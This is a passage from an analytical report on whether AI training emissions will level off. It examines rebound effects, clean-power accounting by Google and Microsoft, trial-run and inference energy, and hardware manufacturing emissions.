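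In a 2025 paper on the Jevons paradox in AI, Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argued for a broader idea of rebound. According to Gujral and colleagues, the three argue that efficiency doesn't guarantee lower total impacts because business incentives, regulation and social norms also determine how companies use AI. Gujral and colleagues give the example of companies that add AI to search engines, office programs and phones as it becomes cheaper to run. Each addition uses little energy, and some users never asked for it. A price elasticity may not capture these decisions, because users often pay nothing extra. But the broader idea is harder to test, because almost any growth in AI could be attributed to business incentives.

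Emissions forecasts depend on what drives the growth of computing. If efficiency drives it, more efficient chips could make emissions rise faster. If investment drives it, more efficient chips reduce emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and electricity use could level off once spending does. The evidence since 2023 favours investment as the main short-term cause, but it covers too few years to separate the effects of efficiency and investment over a longer period.

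### Five tests for claims of a plateau

Gujral and colleagues, from the universities of Toronto and Edinburgh, set out five tests for what anyone predicting a plateau should have to demonstrate. They avoid the question of cause.

| Test | Question | Evidence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Is the claim about totals or about efficiency? | Total impacts fall, not only impacts per task |
| Boundary | What does the count include? | Accounts that cover the whole system and list what they leave out |
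| Reinvestment | What happens to the savings? | Developers don't use them for more computing |
| Burden shifting | Has the impact fallen or moved? | It hasn't moved to another place, time or stage of production |
| Governance | What ensures that total use falls? | Binding limits on energy, water and materials |

They applied the tests to sustainability reporting by Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the data-centre company Equinix. All five failed the governance test, since none had committed to limiting its total use. Google also failed the metric test, because it emphasised its sixfold gain in efficiency while its electricity use rose by 27%. Microsoft also failed the burden-shifting test, because emissions from its own operations and purchased energy had fallen but its total emissions had risen as it expanded its cloud and AI services.

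Patterson's forecast failed on reinvestment, burden shifting and governance. Gujral and colleagues argue that even if companies train large models less often, they may use more energy to adapt and test them, generate artificial training data and answer users' questions.

The metric test is the most useful for this dispute because it separates the savings that Patterson's team measured from the fall in total emissions that it predicted. The tests also overlap, so passing the first two would mean passing the next two. If a complete count showed that total impacts were falling, companies couldn't have reinvested all the savings or moved the impacts elsewhere.

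The governance test is different because it concerns whether a fall in electricity use would last. Use could fall without any binding limit, for example if investors lost interest in AI, so a forecast that fails this test could still be right.

### Limits on budgets, chips and grid connections

Computing can't grow four- or fivefold a year for long. EPRI expects the growth to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s". Patterson's team may therefore be right about a plateau even if efficiency never catches up, because developers could run short of money, chips or electricity.

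Budgets are one limit on the growth of computing. xAI's data centre in Memphis, where it trained Grok-3, cost an estimated $7 billion, and EPRI calculates that a single training site could cost hundreds of billions by 2030 if the trend continues. Spending had not levelled off by late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

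A plateau in emissions depends much more on a plateau in spending than on faster progress in efficiency. If developers spent the same amount on new chips each year, they would get 49% more computing each time, and the chips would be about 40% more efficient. The electricity needed to run each year's purchase would therefore rise by only about 6% a year. With a modest improvement in carbon intensity, emissions from that electricity would stay level or fall.

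The supply of chips is a firmer limit. Computing for the largest language models grows about fivefold a year, but the computing power of all AI chips sold grows only about 2.5-fold. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of the world's new computing power would double every year. Starting from 1%, that share would reach 100% in less than seven years. Training can temporarily outgrow the chip supply while developers move chips from other work, but eventually it has to slow to the same rate. Even at 2.5-fold growth, electricity use would rise by about 80% a year.

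Waits for grid connections are already delaying new data centres. Ostrovsky doubts that this will stop the growth, because electricity costs little compared with chips, so companies that can afford the chips can usually afford the power. Many companies have built their own gas-fired generators instead of waiting for a connection. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. Data centres can also partly shut down at times of peak demand. If this reduced their yearly consumption by just 0.25%, the American grid would have room for another 76 gigawatts.

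The power demand of a single training run may also become a problem. If the trend continues, a frontier run could need 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, while the largest American power plant can generate about 7. Developers could then spread a run over several sites, as Google has already done with its Gemini models.

If power did become the binding limit, saving energy would matter far more than its 2–6% share of costs suggests, because developers could use the saved power to run more chips. EPRI warns that a breakthrough in chip efficiency might then speed up the growth of computing instead of reducing the demand for power. Developers would use all the electricity they could get, so electricity use would level off at the limit of supply, but efficiency gains wouldn't make it shrink.

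## Do clean electricity and offsets cancel the emissions?

A data centre can use more electricity every year and still emit less if its electricity gets cleaner faster than its use grows. Patterson and colleagues went further and counted each new megawatt-hour as offset by yearly purchases of new renewable energy, "albeit not necessarily in the same location". Companies and their critics use similar language for four practices that affect power plants very differently: siting, yearly matching, hourly matching and carbon offsets.

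### What each practice changes

*Siting* means building or renting a data centre on a cleaner grid. Sending the data there by optical fibre takes little energy. But the extra electricity the data centre needs may not come from the grid's average mix of power plants. If the local dams and reactors already run at full output, a gas plant may have to supply it. Many grids are also clean only at certain hours. In 2020, Google's site in Chile had a high share of carbon-free power from six in the morning to eight in the evening, but not at night.

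*Yearly matching* means buying enough renewable energy certificates to cover a year's electricity use. Each certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable generation and gives its owner the right to claim that power. Companies often get certificates through a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract for a plant's output, but they can also buy "unbundled" certificates, which come without the electricity. A long contract can get a new wind farm built, while buying an unbundled certificate from an old wind farm usually changes only who may claim the power. In both cases, the data centre still uses whatever the local grid supplies on a windless night.

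*Hourly matching* means buying clean power generated on the same grid in the same hour as the data centre uses it. Wind and solar can't cover every hour alone, so the buyer also has to pay for batteries or for steady sources such as geothermal and nuclear plants. However, a company can also match its hours by contracting for an existing dam or reactor, which adds no clean power and leaves other customers with a dirtier mix.

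A *carbon offset* pays to reduce or avoid emissions elsewhere and changes nothing at the data centre or on its grid. Its value depends on what would have happened without the payment, for example whether anyone would have cut down the protected forest. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* describes the potential of offsets as limited and cites a 2023 Guardian investigation, which reported that more than 90% of the rainforest offsets from the largest certifier were worthless. Google had used offsets to call its operations carbon-neutral since 2007, but dropped the claim starting in 2023.

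### One data centre, three totals

An invented example shows how far the counts can differ. A data centre uses 100,000 megawatt-hours a year on a grid that emits 500 grams per kilowatt-hour. Its owner contracts for all 100,000 megawatt-hours that a wind farm in the same market generates each year. The data centre needs power steadily but the wind varies, so only 65,000 of those megawatt-hours are generated when the data centre can use them. The grid's other generators, including fossil-fuel plants, supply the remaining 35,000.

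| Way of counting | First year | After electricity use and wind purchases both double |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 50,000 t | 100,000 t |
| Market-based, matched by the year | 0 t | 0 t |
| Matched by the hour | 17,500 t | 35,000 t |

The owner could also buy 17,500 tonnes of offsets in the first year and claim net-zero emissions even on the hourly count.

The wind farm's effect on the atmosphere depends on what power it replaces, and none of these totals measures that effect. If it replaces coal power at 900 grams per kilowatt-hour, it saves 90,000 tonnes a year, more than the data centre's location-based emissions. If it replaces power at 300 grams, in a region that already has plenty of wind power, it saves only 30,000 tonnes. The contract saves nothing if the developer would have built the wind farm without it. The location-based total therefore overstates a company's net effect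 when its purchases get new plants built, and the market-based total understates it when they don't.

### Purchases that build new plants

A purchase of clean power has *additionality* if the power would not otherwise exist. The plateau side has a good case that many purchases meet this test. Lenders want to know that a wind or solar farm will have a steady income, and a large technology company can promise to buy its power for 15 or 20 years. Patterson and colleagues wrote that in some countries these companies did more to finance renewable energy than government subsidies did.

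Google signed contracts for over 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined, according to its *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) puts Google's whole portfolio at nearly 35 gigawatts, about a quarter of what the four largest American cloud and data-centre companies have contracted. DCD (2025) attributes much of a 12% fall in Google's data-centre energy emissions in 2024 to more than 25 new projects that came online that year.

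Google's contracts also show how much additionality can vary. In Iowa, Google agreed to buy power for 25 years from Duane Arnold, a closed nuclear plant that its owner plans to restart in 2029. Without a large buyer, the plant might well have stayed shut. In Pennsylvania, Google agreed to pay $3 billion over 20 years for power from the Holtwood and Safe Harbor dams, which have run since before the Second World War. That contract may help keep the dams in good repair, but the dams were already producing most of the power.

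New clean power plants also take years to come online, whereas xAI built its gas-powered data centre in 122 days. Microsoft has contracts for 40 gigawatts of clean power, of which 19 are online, according to Quartz (2026). Google should start buying power from small reactors in Tennessee between 2030 and 2035, and from a fusion plant in Virginia in the early 2030s, if the fusion technology works.

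### The companies' totals by both methods

Companies report emissions from purchased energy, nearly all of it electricity, as *scope 2*. *Scope 1* is what they emit directly, for example from backup generators, and *scope 3* covers their suppliers, construction and products. The figures for Alphabet, Google's parent company, come from Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, and the figures for Microsoft's electricity come from its *2026 Environmental Data Fact Sheet* (2026).

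| Million tonnes of CO2 equivalent | Google, 2025 | Microsoft, year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope 2, location-based | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| Scope 2, market-based | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| All emissions, with market-based scope 2 | 18.8 | 20 |
| All emissions, with location-based scope 2 | 31.2 | 29 |

These company-wide totals don't show how much came from training.

Between the 2020 and 2024 financial years, Microsoft's location-based scope 2 emissions rose from 4.3 to 10.0 million tonnes, while its market-based figure fell from 0.46 to 0.26 million. In 2025 the market-based figure rose about tenfold. Microsoft attributed the rise in its total emissions to the growth of its data centres and a pause in buying "non-additional, unbundled" certificates, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals*.

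Microsoft didn't publish the size of each effect, but its figures allow an estimate. In 2024, its market-based scope 2 emissions were 2.6% of its location-based ones. At the same ratio, they would have been about 0.3 million tonnes in 2025 instead of 2.7 million. The other 2.4 million tonnes were added because Microsoft's purchases covered less of its electricity use. *Microsoft’s emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* (Day, 2026) reports that total emissions rose from 16 to 20 million tonnes, so the lower coverage accounts for more than half of the rise. Most of the reported increase was therefore not new pollution in that year. Similarly, the very low figures of earlier years depended heavily on certificates that Microsoft now calls non-additional.

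Observers disagree about Microsoft's intentions in making the change. S&P Global (2026) argues that money spent on new plants instead of certificates will add carbon-free capacity. That seems right if Microsoft spends the savings that way, and its reported figures are already less misleading. A month before the figures came out, though, Paullin (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Clean Energy Reversal Collides With Virginia's Climate Goals* that the company was backing away from a key climate promise. Microsoft still aims to be carbon-negative by 2030, removing more carbon than it emits.

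The gap between Google's location-based and market-based scope 2 emissions depends mostly on the region. In North America, location-based emissions are 11.7 million tonnes and market-based emissions are only 0.8 million. In the Asia-Pacific region, they are 2.2 million and 1.9 million, because Google has few clean-power contracts there. The region accounts for 15% of the company's location-based total and two-thirds of its market-based total.

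Google reports that renewable sources matched 100% of its electricity use in 2025. This figure is a worldwide yearly total, so a surplus in one region can make up for a shortfall in another. It counts renewable power already on the local grids as well as what Google bought. The market-based method is stricter about location, since a company can count certificates only from the market where it used the electricity.

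Google aims to halve its emissions between 2019 and 2030. By 2025 they had risen by more than 80%, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals*, and the company now calls the goal "intentionally aspirational". Its total for this goal leaves out emissions from some purchased goods and services, so it is smaller than the total in the table.

Amazon's emissions rose by more than 16% in 2025, to 58% above their 2019 level, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI race weakens climate pledges at Google, Amazon*. The company still plans to reach net zero by 2040. In November 2026 it added a target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Amazon could meet this target and still emit more from electricity than it did in 2019 if its consumption grew more than 2.9-fold. Google's electricity use had already grown 3.5-fold between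 2019 and 2025.

Meta's market-based emissions for training Llama 3.1 were zero, but Barrett (2026), in *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar*, reported in November that the company was reconsidering the goal as building for AI sharply increased its emissions.

### Whether matching lowers the grid's emissions

Nobody can observe which power plants developers would have built without a company's purchases, so the best evidence comes from computer models of the power system. In a 2024 article in Joule, Qingyu Xu, Jesse Jenkins and colleagues at Princeton University modeled several purchasing strategies. Yearly matching had almost no effect on the system's emissions in the long run, because the wind and solar farms that companies paid for mostly replaced others that developers would have built anyway. Hourly matching did reduce emissions, since companies had to pay for clean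 power when it was scarce, but it cost more.

The result for yearly matching depends on wind and solar being cheap enough to compete without the companies' help. Where they aren't, or where a developer can't borrow without a long contract, yearly matching reduces emissions more. The model still gives serious reason to doubt that a 100% yearly match proves zero emissions.

Google reports that the carbon-free share of its data centres' electricity, counted hour by hour, fell from 66% in 2024 to 65% in 2025, while their total electricity use rose by 38% to 42 terawatt-hours. The electricity that wasn't carbon-free therefore grew by roughly 40%, from about 10.3 to 14.7 terawatt-hours, yet Google's market-based scope 2 emissions fell by 3%. Even efficient gas plants, at 400 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, would have emitted about 5.9 million tonnes to supply those 14.7 terawatt-hours, twice Google's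 market-based figure.

The electricity itself has become only slightly cleaner. Dividing Google's 2025 emissions by its energy use of 44 terawatt-hours gives about 344 grams per kilowatt-hour location-based and 64 market-based. Schneider and colleagues give 366 and 135 for 2023. The comparison is rough because the 44 terawatt-hours include some fuel. It suggests that the grids improved by about 3% a year while the market-based intensity halved over the two years.

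*Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reports an independent estimate that ignores contracts for clean electricity. Harvard researchers modelled 403 of the largest US data centres from May 2024 to April 2025. Generating the centres' 82 terawatt-hours of electricity emitted 25.7 million tonnes of CO2, about as much as Denmark emits and two to three times earlier estimates. More than half of the electricity came from fossil fuels. The average was 313 grams per kilowatt-hour, whereas yearly matching can reduce the figure to zero on paper. The researchers had to rely on modelling because companies publish little about individual sites.

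### The accounting rules under revision

The market-based method can also count the same clean power twice. If a wind farm sells its certificates to one company, other customers who calculate their emissions from the grid's average mix still benefit from that wind farm, because the average includes it. A "residual mix" avoids this by leaving out power whose certificates someone has already bought. Ernst & Young's review notes that comprehensive residual-mix figures exist only for Europe. Double counting therefore remains possible elsewhere, including in North America, where most of Google's clean-power claims apply.

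The GHG Protocol's proposed revision would let companies subtract clean power only if a plant generated it in the same hour they used electricity and could deliver it to the grid they used. Google has started to prepare by buying "granular" certificates, which record the hour of generation, though few are on sale so far. The standards board is still weighing alternatives, so companies can continue to match clean power to their electricity use over a whole year.

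Hourly rules would bring the market-based figures closer to what happens on the grid, but they wouldn't settle additionality, because power from an old dam would still qualify. They also wouldn't impose the binding limits on total use that Gujral and colleagues call for. In their view, companies substitute renewable matching and net-zero commitments for such limits.

### How far cleaner electricity can go

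The world's cleanest grids emit 15 to 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, according to Morand's team. If purchases and siting worked perfectly and brought every data centre down to that level from the American average of 429 grams, emissions per kilowatt-hour would fall by a factor of 21 to 29. This is larger than any other single gain in Patterson's list of practices, but developers can make it only once.

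How long a one-time saving lasts depends on how fast electricity use grows. If use grows by a factor of *g* each year, the growth cancels a saving by a factor of *s* after ln *s* ÷ ln *g* years.

| Yearly growth of electricity use | Example | Years until a 21- to 29-fold saving is used up |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Largest training runs, 2020–2025 | 2.8–3.1 |
| 2-fold | AI data centres' power needs | 4.4–4.8 |
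| 1.38-fold | Google's data centres in 2025 | 9.5–10.4 |

After that time, emissions would be back at their starting level and still growing. In practice, the saving would come gradually because grids take decades to change.

Morand's team simulated a gradual shift to cleaner electricity. For the models in its sample released from 2019 onwards, it cut the carbon intensity of electricity by 25% a year, so a 2025 model used electricity with less than a fifth of the original intensity. Few grids have improved nearly that fast. Emissions per model still rose significantly, and the trend looked much the same with and without the cuts. A 25% annual cut can cancel at most 33% annual growth in electricity use (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33), and it doesn't reduce emissions from making the hardware.

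Those who expect emissions to level off can reply, with good reason, that electricity use can't keep doubling either. If Google's data centres doubled their use every year from 42 terawatt-hours in 2025, by about 2035 they would need as much electricity as the whole world generates now. Limits on money, chips and grid connections would stop the growth well before then. If electricity use grew tenfold and then levelled off while carbon intensity fell 21-fold, emissions would end up at about half their present level.

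Both sides' arithmetic is correct, and which prediction holds depends on whether the growth or the clean power comes first. If the growth comes first, emissions rise steeply for years before they fall, and the carbon dioxide from those years stays in the atmosphere. The figures from Google and Microsoft fit this order so far. For emissions to shrink before 2030, as Patterson's team predicted, growth would have to slow sharply or new clean power plants would have to open much faster than they did in 2025.

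### Gas plants and a voluntary pledge

xAI is not the only developer to turn to gas. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed a deal with the oil company Chevron on a planned gas plant in West Texas, whose output would feed a dedicated data-centre campus. Google hasn't ruled out gas for new data centres in the short term, and its sustainability chief, Kate Brandt, has pointed to "market realities" and the part gas plays in keeping grids reliable.

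A dedicated gas plant largely removes the advantage of building a data centre where the grid is clean, because the data centre no longer draws on that grid. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. Small gas turbines emit roughly 500 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, so supplying it would release about 440,000 tonnes a year. If the data centre's owner runs the turbines, these emissions are also harder to reduce on paper, because they count as scope 1, from which the owner can't subtract renewable certificates. For comparison, Google's entire scope 1 emissions in 2025 were 86,100 tonnes. If a separate power company runs the plant, the emissions fall under the data centre's scope 2 instead, where certificates may reduce the market-based figure.

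Gas plants can run for decades, so a developer who builds one to avoid a two-year wait may keep using it long after cleaner power becomes available. The plant will emit less if it runs regularly only until then and afterward serves as a backup.

Governments have so far responded with a voluntary promise. Türkiye and the United Nations' telecommunication agency launched the *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* on 16 November 2026, at the COP31 climate talks in Antalya. Signatories agree to take steps such as powering a larger share of data centres with low-emission energy, improving efficiency and sharing data on environmental impacts, but the pledge's objectives "create no new obligations". The pledge doesn't specify whether clean power has to match a data centre's use by the year or by the hour, so a company could keep the promise with the kind of certificates that Microsoft has stopped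 buying.

The pledge had ninety signatories at its launch, including nine countries, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). South Korea was the only large user of AI among those countries, and Alibaba was the only large technology company to sign. The United States did not attend the talks. The most obvious criticism is that the pledge sets out ambitions without holding signatories accountable for them, as the title of World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) suggests. The pledge stays open for signature until the next climate talks at the end of 2027, when the signatories are due to review their progress for the first time.

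## What training figures leave out: trial runs, use and manufacture

Both projections cover only training, and well-known figures such as GPT-3's 552 tonnes cover only the run that produced the finished model. Emissions that level off for training alone can still rise when trial runs, inference and hardware manufacturing are included.

### Trial runs

Developers test settings, designs and mixtures of training data in smaller or shorter runs, and some of these fail. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025) measured the emissions from this testing for OLMo, a series of open language models with up to 13 billion active parameters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* did the same for the later Olmo 3.

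| Source of emissions | OLMo series | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 312 t | 647 t |
| Trial runs | 159 t | 2,757 t |
| Generating artificial training data | not listed | 675 t |
| Making the hardware | 22 t | 172 t |
| Total | 493 t | 4,251 t |

The 813 trial runs for the OLMo series emitted half as much as the final runs. For Olmo 3, trial runs emitted more than four times as much as the final runs. Its developers trained the models in several stages, each needing its own experiments. Trials took 68.5% of the computing time in the first and largest stage, and more than 91% in the later stages that turn a general text model into an assistant.

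The 2026 paper compares trial runs' overall share of GPU-hours, 82%, with "~50%" in the earlier study. But that 50% is the ratio of trial runs to final runs, not their share of the total. Trial runs took about 41% of the OLMo series' GPU-hours, so the share doubled. Total emissions grew less than the published figures suggest, because the 2026 figures include the electricity used by the rest of the server, while the 2025 figures cover only the GPUs and the building's overhead. If the 2025 figures made the same allowance for the rest of the server, the OLMo total would be about 840 tonnes, and Olmo 3 would have emitted five times that amount, not nearly nine times.

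Commercial developers show a similar pattern in their spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing for research and development. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. Energy use may not match these shares exactly, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

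If trial runs always used the same multiple of a final run's energy, including them would raise the estimate of emissions but not its growth rate. If the multiple is growing, as the two OLMo studies suggest, emissions from training are rising faster than the published figures for final runs indicate. Google's measurements for 2019–2021 avoid this problem because they included research and testing.

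### Inference's share of AI energy

No company has published a reliable current figure for how AI's energy use divides between training and inference. Google's figure of three-fifths for inference predates ChatGPT. Two papers from May 2026 disagree. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) describes inference as a minority of AI's computing energy, while *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) calls it the vast majority. Neither supports its claim with a measured share. *Small is Sufficient* (2025), which projects the energy use of American data centres, assumes that inference accounts for 60%.

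For AI video, *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that training accounts for about a third of the 2026 footprint and that inference dominates. The training estimate is weak because it scales up a few published runs of small open models.

Some of the disagreement may be about definitions. Developers now train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes a large number of answers and a program rewards the good ones. Writing those answers takes the same kind of computation as serving users. It used 87% of the energy of the training stages specific to the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. An analyst would count this energy as training if sorting by purpose, but could count it as inference if sorting by type of computation.

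Use of a popular model can soon emit more carbon than its training did, though use of a model with few users may never do so. Morrison and colleagues simulated use of OLMo 2 7B, whose final training run emitted 52 tonnes. On a fully busy chip, the model would have to answer about 21 billion queries to emit as much again. On a chip that received one query per second, about 1 billion would be enough, because the chip would draw power while doing little work. A service with a billion queries a day would pass the first total in three weeks and the second in one day.

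### What one query uses

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed measurement by a large provider. Everyone who wrote it works at Google, including David Patterson and Jeff Dean, who also co-wrote the plateau article. The paper puts the median text prompt in Google's Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, about what a television uses in nine seconds. At that rate, the electricity used to train GPT-3 would answer about 5.4 billion prompts.

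The team measured the power drawn by the machines that served Gemini, including those running smaller models that sort and route prompts. It added the data centre's overhead and divided by the number of prompts. The AI chips used 0.14 watt-hours per prompt, and the processors and memory of their host computers used 0.06. Idle machines kept ready for sudden demand and the building's overhead used about 0.02 each. The result would have been 0.10 if the team had counted only the AI chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

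The figure is less suitable for estimating Gemini's total energy use. The team calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the average for the model that served the median prompt. It chose the median because a small number of prompts use far more energy than the rest. Those prompts still count towards the total, so multiplying 0.24 watt-hours by the number of prompts would probably give too low an estimate.

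The figure also leaves out training, data storage, networks outside the data centre and users' own devices, and it covers only text. Leaving out devices may matter little, because Patterson and colleagues estimated that machine learning used at most 1.5% of mobile phones' energy in 2022, or 0.6 to 0.9 terawatt-hours worldwide, and that it used several times more on Google's servers. Images and video are a bigger omission because they take much more energy than text.

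Another objection to the emissions figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is that it uses Google's market-based carbon intensity of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. With the location-based intensity of 345 grams, the same prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much.

Elsworth and colleagues also report that the energy for the median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. That implies the median prompt used about 8 watt-hours in May 2024, well above the 3 watt-hours Alex de Vries had estimated for a ChatGPT prompt in 2023, so part of the improvement may reflect an inefficient start. The median can also fall when Google moves ordinary prompts to a smaller model, so the quality of the answers may not have stayed the same.

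### Cheaper tasks and longer tasks

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, found the same trend across the industry. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a summary of the agency's April 2026 report. Replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1% of what data centres consume.

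Yet the electricity use of data centres built for AI rose by 50% in 2025. More people used AI, and they used it for more demanding tasks. The IEA reports that video generation, reasoning and *agentic* tasks, in which a model plans and carries out a series of steps, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as generating simple text. *La IA agéntica promete hacer tareas completas por nosotros* (Parolari, 2026) describes a study from the Korean university KAIST in which some agent queries used up to 136.5 times as much energy as a chatbot query. An agent repeatedly calls the model and outside tools, and the chips stay switched on while it waits for results.

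As a hypothetical example of how these trends combine, a service starts with a billion queries a day, each 1,000 tokens long. At a thousandth of a watt-hour per token, each query uses 1 watt-hour. If the energy per token then falls tenfold while either the number of queries or their length rises twentyfold, the service's total energy use doubles.

| | Energy per query | Queries per day | Electricity per day |
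|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 Wh | 1 billion | 1 GWh |
| Twenty times as many queries | 0.1 Wh | 20 billion | 2 GWh |
| Twenty times as many tokens per query | 2 Wh | 1 billion | 2 GWh |

Electricity use doubles in both cases. A company could truthfully report a tenfold fall in energy per query in the first case, but in the second only energy per token has fallen. If the number of queries and their length both rose twentyfold, electricity use would be 40 times as high as at the start.

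Google's monthly AI use rose from 9.7 trillion tokens in 2024 to 480 trillion in 2025 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to company figures collected in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026). The first increase was about 50-fold, over roughly the same period in which energy per median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold. If energy per token had fallen by the same factor, total electricity use for these tokens would have risen by about half. The next increase was about sevenfold, and a tenfold yearly improvement in efficiency would more than offset it. This comparison is rough because tokens and prompts are different units, and improvements for simple prompts may not carry over to Google's other uses of AI.

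Efficiency could therefore limit the energy used by inference if it keeps improving this quickly. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) takes this more optimistic view. In its scenario with improved efficiency, a billion queries a day use 0.8 gigawatt-hours, even if a tenth involve long reasoning. Over a year, that is less than 1% of what Google's data centres used in 2025. The paper describes training, rapid adoption and the concentration of new data centres as greater strains on the grid.

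### Emissions from making the hardware

Researchers usually estimate embodied emissions part by part. For a processor, they start with the area of silicon and the emissions from producing it. They estimate memory and storage by capacity, then add circuit boards, power supplies and cooling. They divide the total by the hours they expect the machine to work, then multiply by the hours a training run used to get that run's share.

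*EcoServe* (2025) found that the host computer around the AI chip accounts for over half of the embodied emissions of AI servers, mainly because of its memory, storage and circuit boards. Estimates for these parts vary. For solid-state storage, the paper uses 0.110 kilograms of CO2 per gigabyte, while academic surveys give 0.160.

The assumed lifetime can make an even larger difference. Morrison and colleagues had no manufacturer's figure for their Nvidia H100 chips, so they used an older estimate of 3,700 kilograms for a server with eight GPUs, or 463 per GPU. Over an assumed four-year life, this comes to 13 grams per GPU-hour. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) drew on a partial footprint from Nvidia and estimated 2,056 kilograms for a server with four H100s, or 514 per GPU. It assumed a ten-year life, which gives 6 grams per GPU-hour.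 A four-year life would have given 15 grams.

Schneider and colleagues assume six years for Google's own hardware. Their embodied emissions for five accelerators range from 386 to 1,101 kilograms each.

Manufacturing's share of the total depends on these assumptions and on how the company counts its electricity.

| Case | Electricity count | Share from manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo series and Olmo 3 | Location-based | 4% |
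| GPT-3's computing on Google's TPU v4 | Location-based | 10% |
| GPT-3's computing on Google's TPU v4 | Market-based | 23% |
| Median Gemini prompt | Location-based | 11% |
| Median Gemini prompt | Market-based | about 30% |
| GPT-4 | National average | 22% |

The GPT-4 share comes from estimates in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*. That paper's method doesn't distinguish between generations of chip-making technology, though its results for manufacturing are consistent with those of Schneider and colleagues.

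Cleaner electricity at data centres raises manufacturing's share of a chip's emissions because it lowers the emissions from running the chip but not those from making it. For the median Gemini prompt, making the hardware accounts for about 0.010 grams, whatever the data centre's electricity source. On a grid at 20 grams per kilowatt-hour, among the cleanest in the world, electricity would add only 0.005 grams, and manufacturing would make up two-thirds of the total. Cleaner power at the chip factories would reduce manufacturing emissions too, but data-centre operators don't control those factories.

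Patterson and colleagues left manufacturing for a larger, future study, but they wrote that information technology's biggest climate challenge was "more likely" to be manufacturing than the electricity used for machine learning. They meant computing equipment of every kind, noting that manufacturers had made 1.54 billion smartphones, 340 million personal computers and 10 million data-centre servers in 2021. For AI chips alone, most published estimates attribute a smaller share of emissions to manufacture than to use, and the remark about all equipment doesn't imply otherwise.

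### Training that saves energy later

Counting inference can also make a high-emission training run look better, much as the search for the Evolved Transformer made up for its own emissions by reducing those of later training. In *distillation*, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Google uses its large Gemini models as teachers for the smaller Flash models, which then answer prompts with much less energy. Training the teacher therefore serves partly to reduce emissions from inference.

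Developers can also train a small model for longer than they would if they only wanted the best result for a given training budget. Morrison and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of when lower emissions in use offset those from the extra training. Training Llama 3.1 8B emitted 420 tonnes, compared with 62 for the older and larger Llama 2 13B. On a fully busy chip, the newer model emits about a third as much per query, so it would make up for its extra 358 tonnes after about 113 billion queries, or just under four months at a billion a day. The newer model is also better, so a fair comparison would use a larger old model, and the newer one would probably make up the difference sooner.

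These savings hold only for a fixed amount of use, and efficient small models encourage new uses, a rebound effect that Morrison and colleagues also mention. Other kinds of extra training increase the energy used for inference. Reinforcement learning raised the scores of Olmo 3's reasoning models on complex problems by 5 to 6 points, but their answers during training averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the models also give long answers to users.

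### A plateau in training and a rise in the total

The invented example can be extended to all three sources. Suppose a company emits 40,000 tonnes a year from training, 60,000 from inference and 10,000 from the manufacture of its hardware. Electricity use then stays level for training and doubles for inference, and manufacturing emissions grow in proportion to total electricity use. The final column shows the result if each unit of electricity also produces only a quarter of the emissions.

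| Thousand tonnes a year | At the start | Inference doubles | Electricity also becomes four times cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Inference | 60 | 120 | 30 |
| Manufacture | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | 110 | 176 | 56 |

In the second column, training emissions have leveled off, as Patterson's team predicted, but the total has risen by 60%. Thompson's team could also be right, because it projected the computing needed for one better model, not how many models developers train.

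The two sides can therefore both be right about the quantities they chose, though total emissions could still fall if electricity becomes cleaner. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025, but that figure doesn't show which part of AI caused the rise. Training could have levelled off while inference surged, or both could have grown rapidly.

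## Projections to 2030 and 2035 and what they assume

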